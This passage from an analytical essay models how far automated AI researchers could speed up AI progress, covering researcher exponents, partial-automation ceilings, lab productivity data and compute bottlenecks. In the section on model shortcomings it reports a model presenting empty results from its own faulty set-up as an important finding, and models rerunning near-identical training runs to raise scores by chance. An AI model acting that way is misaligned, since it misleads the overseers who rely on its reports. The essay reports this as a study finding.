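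The interviewers also asked about separate gains, such as avoiding bugs, choosing better experiments and running them at smaller scale. Multiplying these answers gives a mean of 14 for overall progress, or 28 for software, nearly three times the direct answer. I would put more weight on the direct answer because the separate gains overlap. A researcher who picks a better experiment saves some of the same compute that a colleague would have saved by shrinking it. The separate estimates can also be too low. Researcher 5 listed four gains that multiply to between 1.4 and 1.5, but expected at least a threefold speed-up.

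Five people are too few to settle this, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect AI to advance fairly quickly.

A second set of figures comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. In an informal Slack poll, they asked six AI safety researchers how much slower a researcher would work with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 40% slower, and answers ranged from no slowdown to 80%. Forethought incorrectly describes this as a result from interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading labs depend more on compute than these six did, so they assumed a 60% slowdown instead.

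We can estimate the gain from faster thinking using the slowdown from lost compute. Someone who thinks ten times faster on the same chips has a tenth of the compute for each hour of thought. By the adjusted figure, this person works at 40% efficiency, so the net gain is 10 × 0.4, or fourfold, which corresponds to an α of 0.6. The unadjusted answer would give a sixfold gain and an α of 0.78.

Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the adjusted figure to a 30-fold speed-up and got 7 times the pace. They then estimated by brainstorming that 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by another 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6, which implies a p of about 0.32. Forethought lists the combined figure of 21 among its evidence.

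Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume better researchers than Forethought does. Each of their AIs is as good as a company's best researcher, rather than a copy of one of the company's employees. They asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would move if everyone matched its best person instead of its median one, and the median answer was 6.25 times. Today's companies already employ some of those best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted only a 2.5-fold gain, which they then lowered because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Their overall estimate is 26 times the pace, with an interval from 8 to 139.

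Aschenbrenner's scenario of copying Alec Radford accounts for researcher quality, which a count of researchers leaves out. If the best researchers really are several times as productive as typical ones on the same chips, the quality of the copies could matter as much as a large multiple of their number. The evidence for that productivity gap is the opinions of eight friends.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced their forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast puts the expected date of full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later, largely because the group now expects smaller speed-ups from AI before then.

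### Comparing the exponents

Greenblatt's own estimate for algorithmic progress is

pace = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because he reasons that a company with staff working X times faster and X times the experiment compute would progress X times faster. He finds any labour exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. His exponent of 0.55 is for staff speed, so it corresponds to Forethought's α, not p, and has to be multiplied by λ to apply to extra headcount.

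Greenblatt also discusses a claim by Anthropic that implies a much lower exponent. In its safety assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, as Greenblatt assumes, then doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times faster. Under Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to work 5.3 times faster to achieve that. He believes they would have to work about 8 times faster under the AI Futures Project's model.

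Each of these statements implies a value of α. The table lists these values and the speedup each gives with a hundred times more researchers, using Forethought's λ of 0.6 throughout.

| Source | Basis | α | p = 0.6 × α | Pace with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, on Anthropic's statement | 40-fold gain doubles overall progress | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.0× |
| Forethought, interviews | Mean of five researchers | 0.40 | 0.24 | 3.1× |
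| Redwood Research, on the AI Futures Project | 8-fold speed doubles overall progress | 0.44 | 0.26 | 3.4× |
| Forethought, simulation | Assumption | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.0× |
| Redwood Research, own estimate | Greenblatt's judgement | 0.55 | 0.33 | 4.6× |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Poll of six, adjusted | 0.60 | 0.36 | 5.3× |

The Anthropic row is the least certain. The company did not define its productivity gain as a gain in speed, and Greenblatt suspects the staff survey behind it mostly captured impressions. He thinks a true 40-fold speed-up would far more than double progress.

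All six rows put the gain from a hundred times as many researchers below tenfold. This agreement means less than it seems to, because every row uses the same λ, for which nobody has good evidence, and several rows share inputs. Forethought's list of methods for estimating the initial speed-up includes two readings of the same five interviews and two results from AI 2027, and one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods also starts from those interviews. For its 900-fold scenario, Forethought settled on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. It deliberately went below most of its estimates because it suspected that weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier gains before full automation.

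Readers can test an exponent against their intuition by imagining a lab with fewer or slower researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. With Forethought's exponents, a lab with a tenth of its researchers would run at half its pace, and a lab whose researchers thought ten times more slowly would run at a third. Believing that a lab could lose nine in ten of its researchers and keep 80% of its pace implies a p of only 0.1, at which even a million times as many researchers would only quadruple the pace.

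The backward test probably overstates how much adding researchers would speed up research. Labs today have roughly the staff they need to keep their chips busy, so losing people leaves chips idle, and extra people would have no idle chips to use. If labour and compute replace each other less easily than the equation assumes, cutting staff by some factor would slow research more than increasing staff by the same factor would speed it up.

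### Why don't academics speed up the frontier?

Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury based on today's human researchers. Academic machine learning employs at least tens of thousands of researchers, yet perhaps a thousand researchers at the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because progress depends on compute, and academics don't have enough of it.

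Aschenbrenner has four replies:

1. Adjusted for quality, there are only thousands of academics, which is probably not many more than the labs employ.
2. Most of them worked on the wrong things, and until recently the great majority did not study language models at all.
3. They lack the labs' private knowledge. They don't know which problems matter, and they often compare a new method with a badly tuned old one, so nobody can tell whether it is an improvement.
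4. Automated researchers would be far better than academics, given the speed and the other advantages he expects them to have.

Whether thousands or tens of thousands of academics join the labs makes less difference than it seems to. If 30,000 academics joined the labs' thousand researchers, with full access to the labs' chips, research would go 2.8 times as fast at p = 0.3. With 5,000 academics, it would go 1.7 times as fast. Either gain would be noticeable but well short of tenfold, even if every academic were as good as a lab researcher.

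In reality, academics do not share the labs' chips. Suppose for illustration that the 30,000 academics have 1% of the labs' experiment compute, and that compute has an exponent of 0.5. They would then progress at 30^0.3 × 0.01^0.5, or 28% of the labs' pace. With 5,000 academics, the figure is 16%. The equation therefore predicts that a large community with few chips contributes little, which fits Bradbury's observation reasonably well. His observation is strong evidence against the view that progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers, but Aschenbrenner claims only a tenfold speedup from a millionfold increase in researchers.

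I think the reply about private knowledge is the best of the four. Automated researchers would work inside the lab, with access to its code, past results and current problems, which academics don't have. The reply about the wrong topics was reasonable in 2024 but gets weaker as more academics work on language models.

The fourth reply is only a partial answer. Thinking faster does not give researchers more chips, so one who thinks a hundred times faster has a hundredth of the compute for each hour of thought. Aschenbrenner believes that so much extra thought would make each experiment far more informative. If he is right, we can learn little about automated researchers from academics, but Bradbury doubts that he is.

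Aschenbrenner adds a counterexample from industry, that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more experiment compute than OpenAI but was not pulling far ahead in algorithms. This is weak evidence because it is a rumour about two companies. Also, at an exponent of 0.5, a company with twice the compute would be only 1.4 times faster, and an outsider would struggle to see a lead of that size.

### Does the exponent hold for a million researchers?

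A formula that fits a doubling of staff may fail for a millionfold increase, and no lab has ever added so many researchers at once. Aschenbrenner cites lab staff growing from tens of people to hundreds over four years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and that research tools and institutions also changed during that time.

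Trammell thinks a constant exponent is implausible at such extremes, because it implies that a lab could reach any speed by adding enough people. He gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. In his model, research effort beyond what current tools and organisation can absorb adds nothing. He calls this capacity to absorb effort parallelisation technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example of it.

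He describes two obstacles specific to AI research. First, some calculations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can form a million different plans, learn from each other's results and combine them.

Unlike human researchers, copies of an AI researcher need no separate training and share their work easily. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time improvement in how many researchers can work together. But today's copies of a model think very alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to train more varied teams eventually.

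A limit on how many researchers can usefully work together weakens the decade-in-a-year claim only if the limit is low. At p = 0.3, a lab needs about 2,150 times its present labour to reach ten times the pace, so a limit at or above that number would still allow Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup. If extra researchers stopped helping at a hundred times the present staff, headcount would give only a fourfold gain, and the rest would have to come from faster researchers or better judgement about what to try. The limit could also rise over time as the automated researchers improve their tools for working together.

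Other modellers also doubt that the exponents are constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from Jones's equation but lets the exponents change, and treats a change as likely once some input becomes scarce. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows for diminishing returns to labour and compute, and draws its parameters at random from ranges. The random draws account for uncertainty about an exponent's value, but not for the possibility that it falls as the workforce grows.

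Trammell proposes an experiment that labs could run now. They would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. A short deadline would separate the loss caused by working in parallel from the effect of the problem getting harder. Researchers could then see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Trammell writes that the question had barely been studied as of July 2026.

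## How much does it matter if humans still do part of the work?

The speed-ups calculated so far apply once AI can do a researcher's whole job. Until then, people do the remaining part, and their speed limits how fast research can go. The economist William Baumol described the general problem in the 1960s. When some kinds of work become much more productive and others don't, the slow kinds take up more and more of people's time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied this to AI, arguing that an essential task that is hard to improve could hold back growth even if AI did nearly everything else. Amdahl's law is a similar rule in computer engineering.

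### The ceiling on partial automation

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 70 of them, instantly and at no cost. People still need 30 hours for the rest, so they finish 3.3 projects in the time that one used to take. If AI takes over a share f of the work, and nothing it produces can stand in for the remainder, the most that labour can speed up is

1 / (1 − f)

Algorithmic progress speeds up less than research labour does, because the lab has no more chips for experiments than before. Partial automation lets each researcher finish more, which is closer to having faster researchers than to having more of them. Forethought's exponent is 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for headcount, and the table uses both.

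| Share of work automated | Most that labour can speed up | Pace of progress, exponent 0.5 | Pace of progress, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 90% | 10× | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| 99% | 100× | 10× | 4.0× |
| 99.95% | 2,000× | 45× | 9.8× |

Even with the more generous exponent, a tenfold pace requires AI to do 99% of the work. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the pace by 3.2, as much as going from zero to 90%.

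The formula overestimates the speedup by assuming that AI's work takes no time or resources. It also assumes that nothing can substitute for the remaining human work, which leads it to underestimate the speedup. For example, a researcher who can get code with almost no effort might build quick versions of several designs instead of thinking hard about which one to build.

### Aschenbrenner's reply and his slower schedule

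Aschenbrenner thinks the economists' model is correct, but he argues that it describes a whole economy, whereas an intelligence explosion requires automating only one small part of it, AI research. People may still cut hair long after AI can do that research.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that some tasks inside AI research will remain slow. He expects the first systems to come close to replacing an engineer while still needing some supervision. They might code better than the best engineers but have blind spots elsewhere. He thinks this phase would last a few years at most, because another generation of models, or the removal of some obvious handicap, would probably close the gaps. He expects that by the time AI reached human level at its weakest skill, it would be far better than people at the skills that are easier to train.

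He therefore offers a slower schedule alongside his main one. The last column below is our own calculation of the share of work that AI would have to take over to produce each speed-up, using the ceiling formula with an exponent of 0.5.

| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up in the essay | Share of work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Engineering, with blind spots in other areas | 1.5× to 2× | 56% to 75% |
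| 2027/28 | More than 90% of research | 3× or more | 89% |
| 2028/29 | All of it | 10× or more | 99% |

Aschenbrenner's figure of a 3-times speedup from systems that automate more than 90% of the work is almost exactly what the strict formula gives, so his schedule already allows for the objection. Its weak point is that it gives AI only about a year to get from 90% to practically everything, and Aschenbrenner himself says the last tenth may be especially hard.

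### What eight times as much code implies

The best public data on how far partial automation has gone come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code into the shared codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

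Thomas Kwa, of METR, worked out how much more research such an increase would imply. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that the other half, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, got no faster. He began with the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the two kinds of work multiply each other, as labour and compute do in Forethought's equation:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

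Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research per person.

He then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, a researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, the formula is Cobb-Douglas, and above 1 the two replace each other easily.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research per person |
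|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster, so only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times as much code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers move almost all their time into coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

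The top row is evidence about the ceiling. With fixed proportions, a researcher whose coding became instant could do twice as much of everything else and would need only twice as much code, so an eightfold rise would make no sense. Kwa thinks it unlikely that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. At exactly 0.5, his formula raises the ceiling from 1/(1−f) to 1/(1−f)², where f is the share of the work that is automated. Automating 90% of the work at no cost would then allow a hundredfold speed-up in labour rather than a tenfold one.

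All of this depends on the extra code being worth writing, and Kwa gives several reasons why it may not be:

- AI may use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Taking the central figure of 1.83 cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold.
- Researchers may be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.
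- Coding with AI is fun, so people may do more of it than the research needs.

He also tried assuming that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. Adding the correction for wordy code lowers it further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. But AI probably also helps with the half of the job that isn't coding, and a speed-up of only 1.3 times there would raise the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

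Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. The doubts about whether the new code is useful also weaken his inference about substitution. If most of the new code has little value, the number of lines could grow eightfold even if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck.

People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work can be wrong. In the 2025 METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff partly because of that finding, the survey's sample size, and the framing of its questions.

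With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 to 2.83 makes research as a whole 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. This is within the 1.5 to 2 times that Aschenbrenner tentatively projected for 2026/27. It is also close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace doubled over a year, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

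### How much of the research AI leads

Lines of code cover only one part of the job. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a broader measure, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through AI that assists, collaborates or leads, to AI that works entirely alone. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

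The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. The estimates are based on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal records and messages for July. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much Claude had contributed. Because Claude graded its own contribution, the percentages are less trustworthy than the upward trend.

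The 26% figure doesn't belong in the ceiling formula, where f counts only work that takes no human time. By that standard, Anthropic's share is still zero. Even if that 26% took no human time, labour would speed up only 1.35 times, well below Kwa's estimate, so most of the gain so far must come from partial help with the other three-quarters. The important number is how many human hours each piece of research still takes, including supervision.

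As AI agents produce more, humans have more to supervise. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half of each week, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* similarly describes code review as the company's new constraint.

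Human checking can cap the speed-up even when AI does all the original work. If a person takes a tenth as long to check a result as they would have taken to produce it, labour can't speed up more than tenfold. Anthropic has started to automate review, and an AI reviewer now reads each proposed change. A test on past changes found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to incidents on the company's website.

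### What models still get wrong

Epoch AI used tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, to test how much checking AI-produced research needs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about the models.

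Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a serious problem for a system that would have to review its own research.

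An 82% score does not mean AI can do 82% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that a manager would have sent every output back for revision. But AI can go quickly from failing at a task to fully automating it. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

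Another Epoch AI test casts some doubt on the usual view, which Anthropic shares, that models can carry out research once people have decided what to research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of improving a trained model. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method trained more slowly, and after adjusting for that, it achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance, and Owen and Bye had to check every result. Newer models that had probably seen the technique in their training data still fell short of it, so carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as choosing them, at least for new training methods.

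Anthropic's own agents did much better when asked how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem with a clear score. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

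The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best November 2025 model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. Because every case began with a human mistake, these results can't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, but they suggest that its judgement is improving quickly.

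Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good taste in problems, because most progress comes from small steps and direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. Under the strict formula, that human share is still too large for Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace. If people still did 5% of the work, labour would speed up at most 20 times and progress about 4.5 times. A tenfold pace needs either a human share of 1% or less, or cheap AI work that can replace a good deal of human judgement. A commenter on Kwa's analysis who works on products reports that such replacement has been limited so far. Their team now tests more ideas at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before.

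Review is the best-supported of the candidate bottlenecks, since Anthropic's account of its staff and Epoch AI's outside tests both point to it. The evidence that choosing ideas is a bottleneck rests more on what staff say about their own work. Either bottleneck could ease within a model generation or two. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do several days' worth of well-defined research under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, within the 2027/28 stage of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule.

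## Does a fixed supply of chips for experiments cap the speed-up?

Even if AI did all the research work that humans do now, automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, which in machine learning usually means training a model and measuring the result. They would not add to the supply of chips, and in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner concedes that they might be left "waiting for their jobs to finish".

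Experiments already use most of a lab's research chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, meaning any training that did not feed directly into a released product.

Aschenbrenner claims that, within this limit, automated researchers could get at least ten times as much progress out of each hour of chip time. With a fixed number of chips, that would be enough for a tenfold pace.

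### Getting ten times more out of the same chips

Most AI researchers already test an idea on a small model and use scaling laws to predict how it will do on a large one. The original Transformer, for example, needed eight GPUs for a few days. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow so much that a model the size of GPT-4 would soon count as small, and one training cluster could run 100,000 experiments of that size in a year.

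The lab researchers Forethought interviewed thought some speed-up was possible with a fixed supply of chips. Small experiments are limited more by coding time than by chips, so very fast coders could run many more of them. But some methods work only on large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage also grows with compute, so a lab that judged it only on small models would have underrated it.

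Aschenbrenner also thinks a lab in a hurry could skip much of the checking before a big training run, where labs spend a lot of compute confirming small gains at large scale. Automated researchers could look only for big gains instead. This seems right, because one noisy test can reveal a tenfold improvement but not a 1% improvement. However, it depends on there being enough big gains to find.

He also expects fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that most projects would need 3 to 10 times less compute if researchers avoided careless bugs, got experiments right the first time and ran only the informative ones. Forethought's interviewees give some reason to doubt that avoiding bugs would save much. Labs debug on small runs before starting large ones, so the experiments that use the most chips lose little to coding errors. One interviewee did expect a significant gain if "bug"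 includes a well-coded experiment that answers a misguided question.

AI might also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments better. An intern at a leading lab told Aschenbrenner that a senior researcher kept rejecting proposed experiments because the results were predictable. AI trained to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments might skip most of them, or stop a large run after the first 1%. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection would help a lot.

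Current AI agents spend money on experiments inefficiently. METR (2026) set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors compete to train in the shortest time, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. The agents had continuous use of four servers of H100 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise and disappeared when METR measured again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but METR estimates that human engineers were better value once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,000. METR attributes some of the waste to its own set-up. It also thinks that cheaper experiments probably wouldn't have led the agents to larger gains, which suggests that they lacked good ideas more than they lacked chips.

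Aschenbrenner also argues that algorithmic progress would free up compute. If automated researchers make training ten times more efficient, the lab can run ten times as many experiments at a given level of ability. He adds that better methods for spreading training across many machines might let a lab experiment on its inference GPUs, the chips that run finished models, giving it at least ten times more compute for experiments. But his automated researchers would be running on those same chips. The efficiency gain also helps only if experiments can stay the same size in absolute terms. If a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the lab's largest training run, better algorithms don't let the lab run more experiments, because it would use the same algorithms to make its largest run more powerful.

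A tenfold gain is still modest by the standard of these replies, since three independent gains of a little over twofold, multiplied together, would reach it. But the replies don't give a rule for how the gain grows with the number of researchers, which is what the objection is about.

### How a ceiling arises

The equation used so far lets extra labour make up for any shortage of chips. Economists have a more general formula that allows for other possibilities, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

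Y = [w · K^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all relative to today, so K = L = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight on compute is w, and ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. Labour can replace missing chips, and the pace rises without limit as labour grows. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^w × L^(1−w), the source of the square-root rule for labour. Each doubling of labour then raises the pace by the same proportion.

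If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. A negative power is a reciprocal, so L^(−0.2) means 1/L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. With unlimited labour, the labour term drops out of the brackets and leaves

Y = [w · K^ρ]^(1/ρ) = w^(1/ρ) · K

This is a maximum speed, and only more chips can raise it. Take w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, with the chips fixed at K = 1. A hundred times the labour gives

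[0.5 + 0.5 × 100^(−0.2)]^(−5) = [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.398]^(−5) = 0.699^(−5) ≈ 6

and unlimited labour gives 0.5^(−5) = 32. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with 1 million times | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
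| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 32× | 1,000× | none |

So Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up needs ρ to be about −0.3 or higher if research labour grows a millionfold, and about −0.2 or higher if it grows a thousandfold.

Estimates from the rest of the economy are mostly lower than that. Tom Davidson sets out the argument, to answer it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed of about 6. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives maximum speeds from about 2 to 100.

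Those ceilings may be too high, because two of Davidson's assumptions raise them. First, he gives compute and labour equal weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that labs spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its weight. With w = 2/3, the maximum speed at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Second, he leaves out the loss from duplicated work. If Forethought's usual exponent of 0.6 applies to the whole research input, the maximum becomes 32^0.6, or 8. Either change alone keeps the maximum below tenfold at ρ = −0.2.

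### What four labs' spending implies

Factories are a poor guide to AI labs, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on the labs themselves. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each lab and year, they estimated the headcount, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

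Their method uses the way a cost-conscious company responds to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy many more chips per researcher. A company that needs them in fixed proportions will keep the same mix. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

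so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and research compute per employee rose by even more. Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate labour and compute are strong substitutes, and there is no maximum speed.

Researchers may need bigger experiments as the best models grow, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. They calculated this by dividing the lab's research compute by the compute in its training runs. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a training run. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so this price rose faster than wages. If researchers could replace large experiments, labs should have shifted towards hiring. With this measure, σ, the elasticity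 of substitution between researchers and experiments, came out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

| Data | σ, total research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
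| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The same data on labs, wages and chip prices therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the test of an idea has to grow with the largest models. If tests can stay the same size, chips have made them steadily cheaper and labs have bought many more. If tests have to grow, each one has become more expensive and labs have kept paying. Whitfill and Wu point out that in the first case the size of the training runs shouldn't affect the estimate of σ, yet including it changed the answer completely. This is weak evidence for the second case, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the two were bound to move together.

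That calculation is the least reliable part of the data. Whitfill and Wu started from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every lab in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went on experiments implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may define research differently. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if it was off by the same factor for every lab in every year, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it was.

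The high estimate isn't safe to extrapolate either. With σ = 2.58 and equal weights, a thousand times the labour would make research 330 times as fast, and a million times the labour about 320,000 times as fast. The estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu measure prices, and a different calculation cut it to 0.89, which makes labour and chips slight complements. They say their robustness checks all gave similar results, but 0.89 implies a maximum speed and 2.58 doesn't.

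### Davidson's case against the ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which is closer to Cobb-Douglas than most estimates from the wider economy. One reason he gives is that economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Another is that those estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

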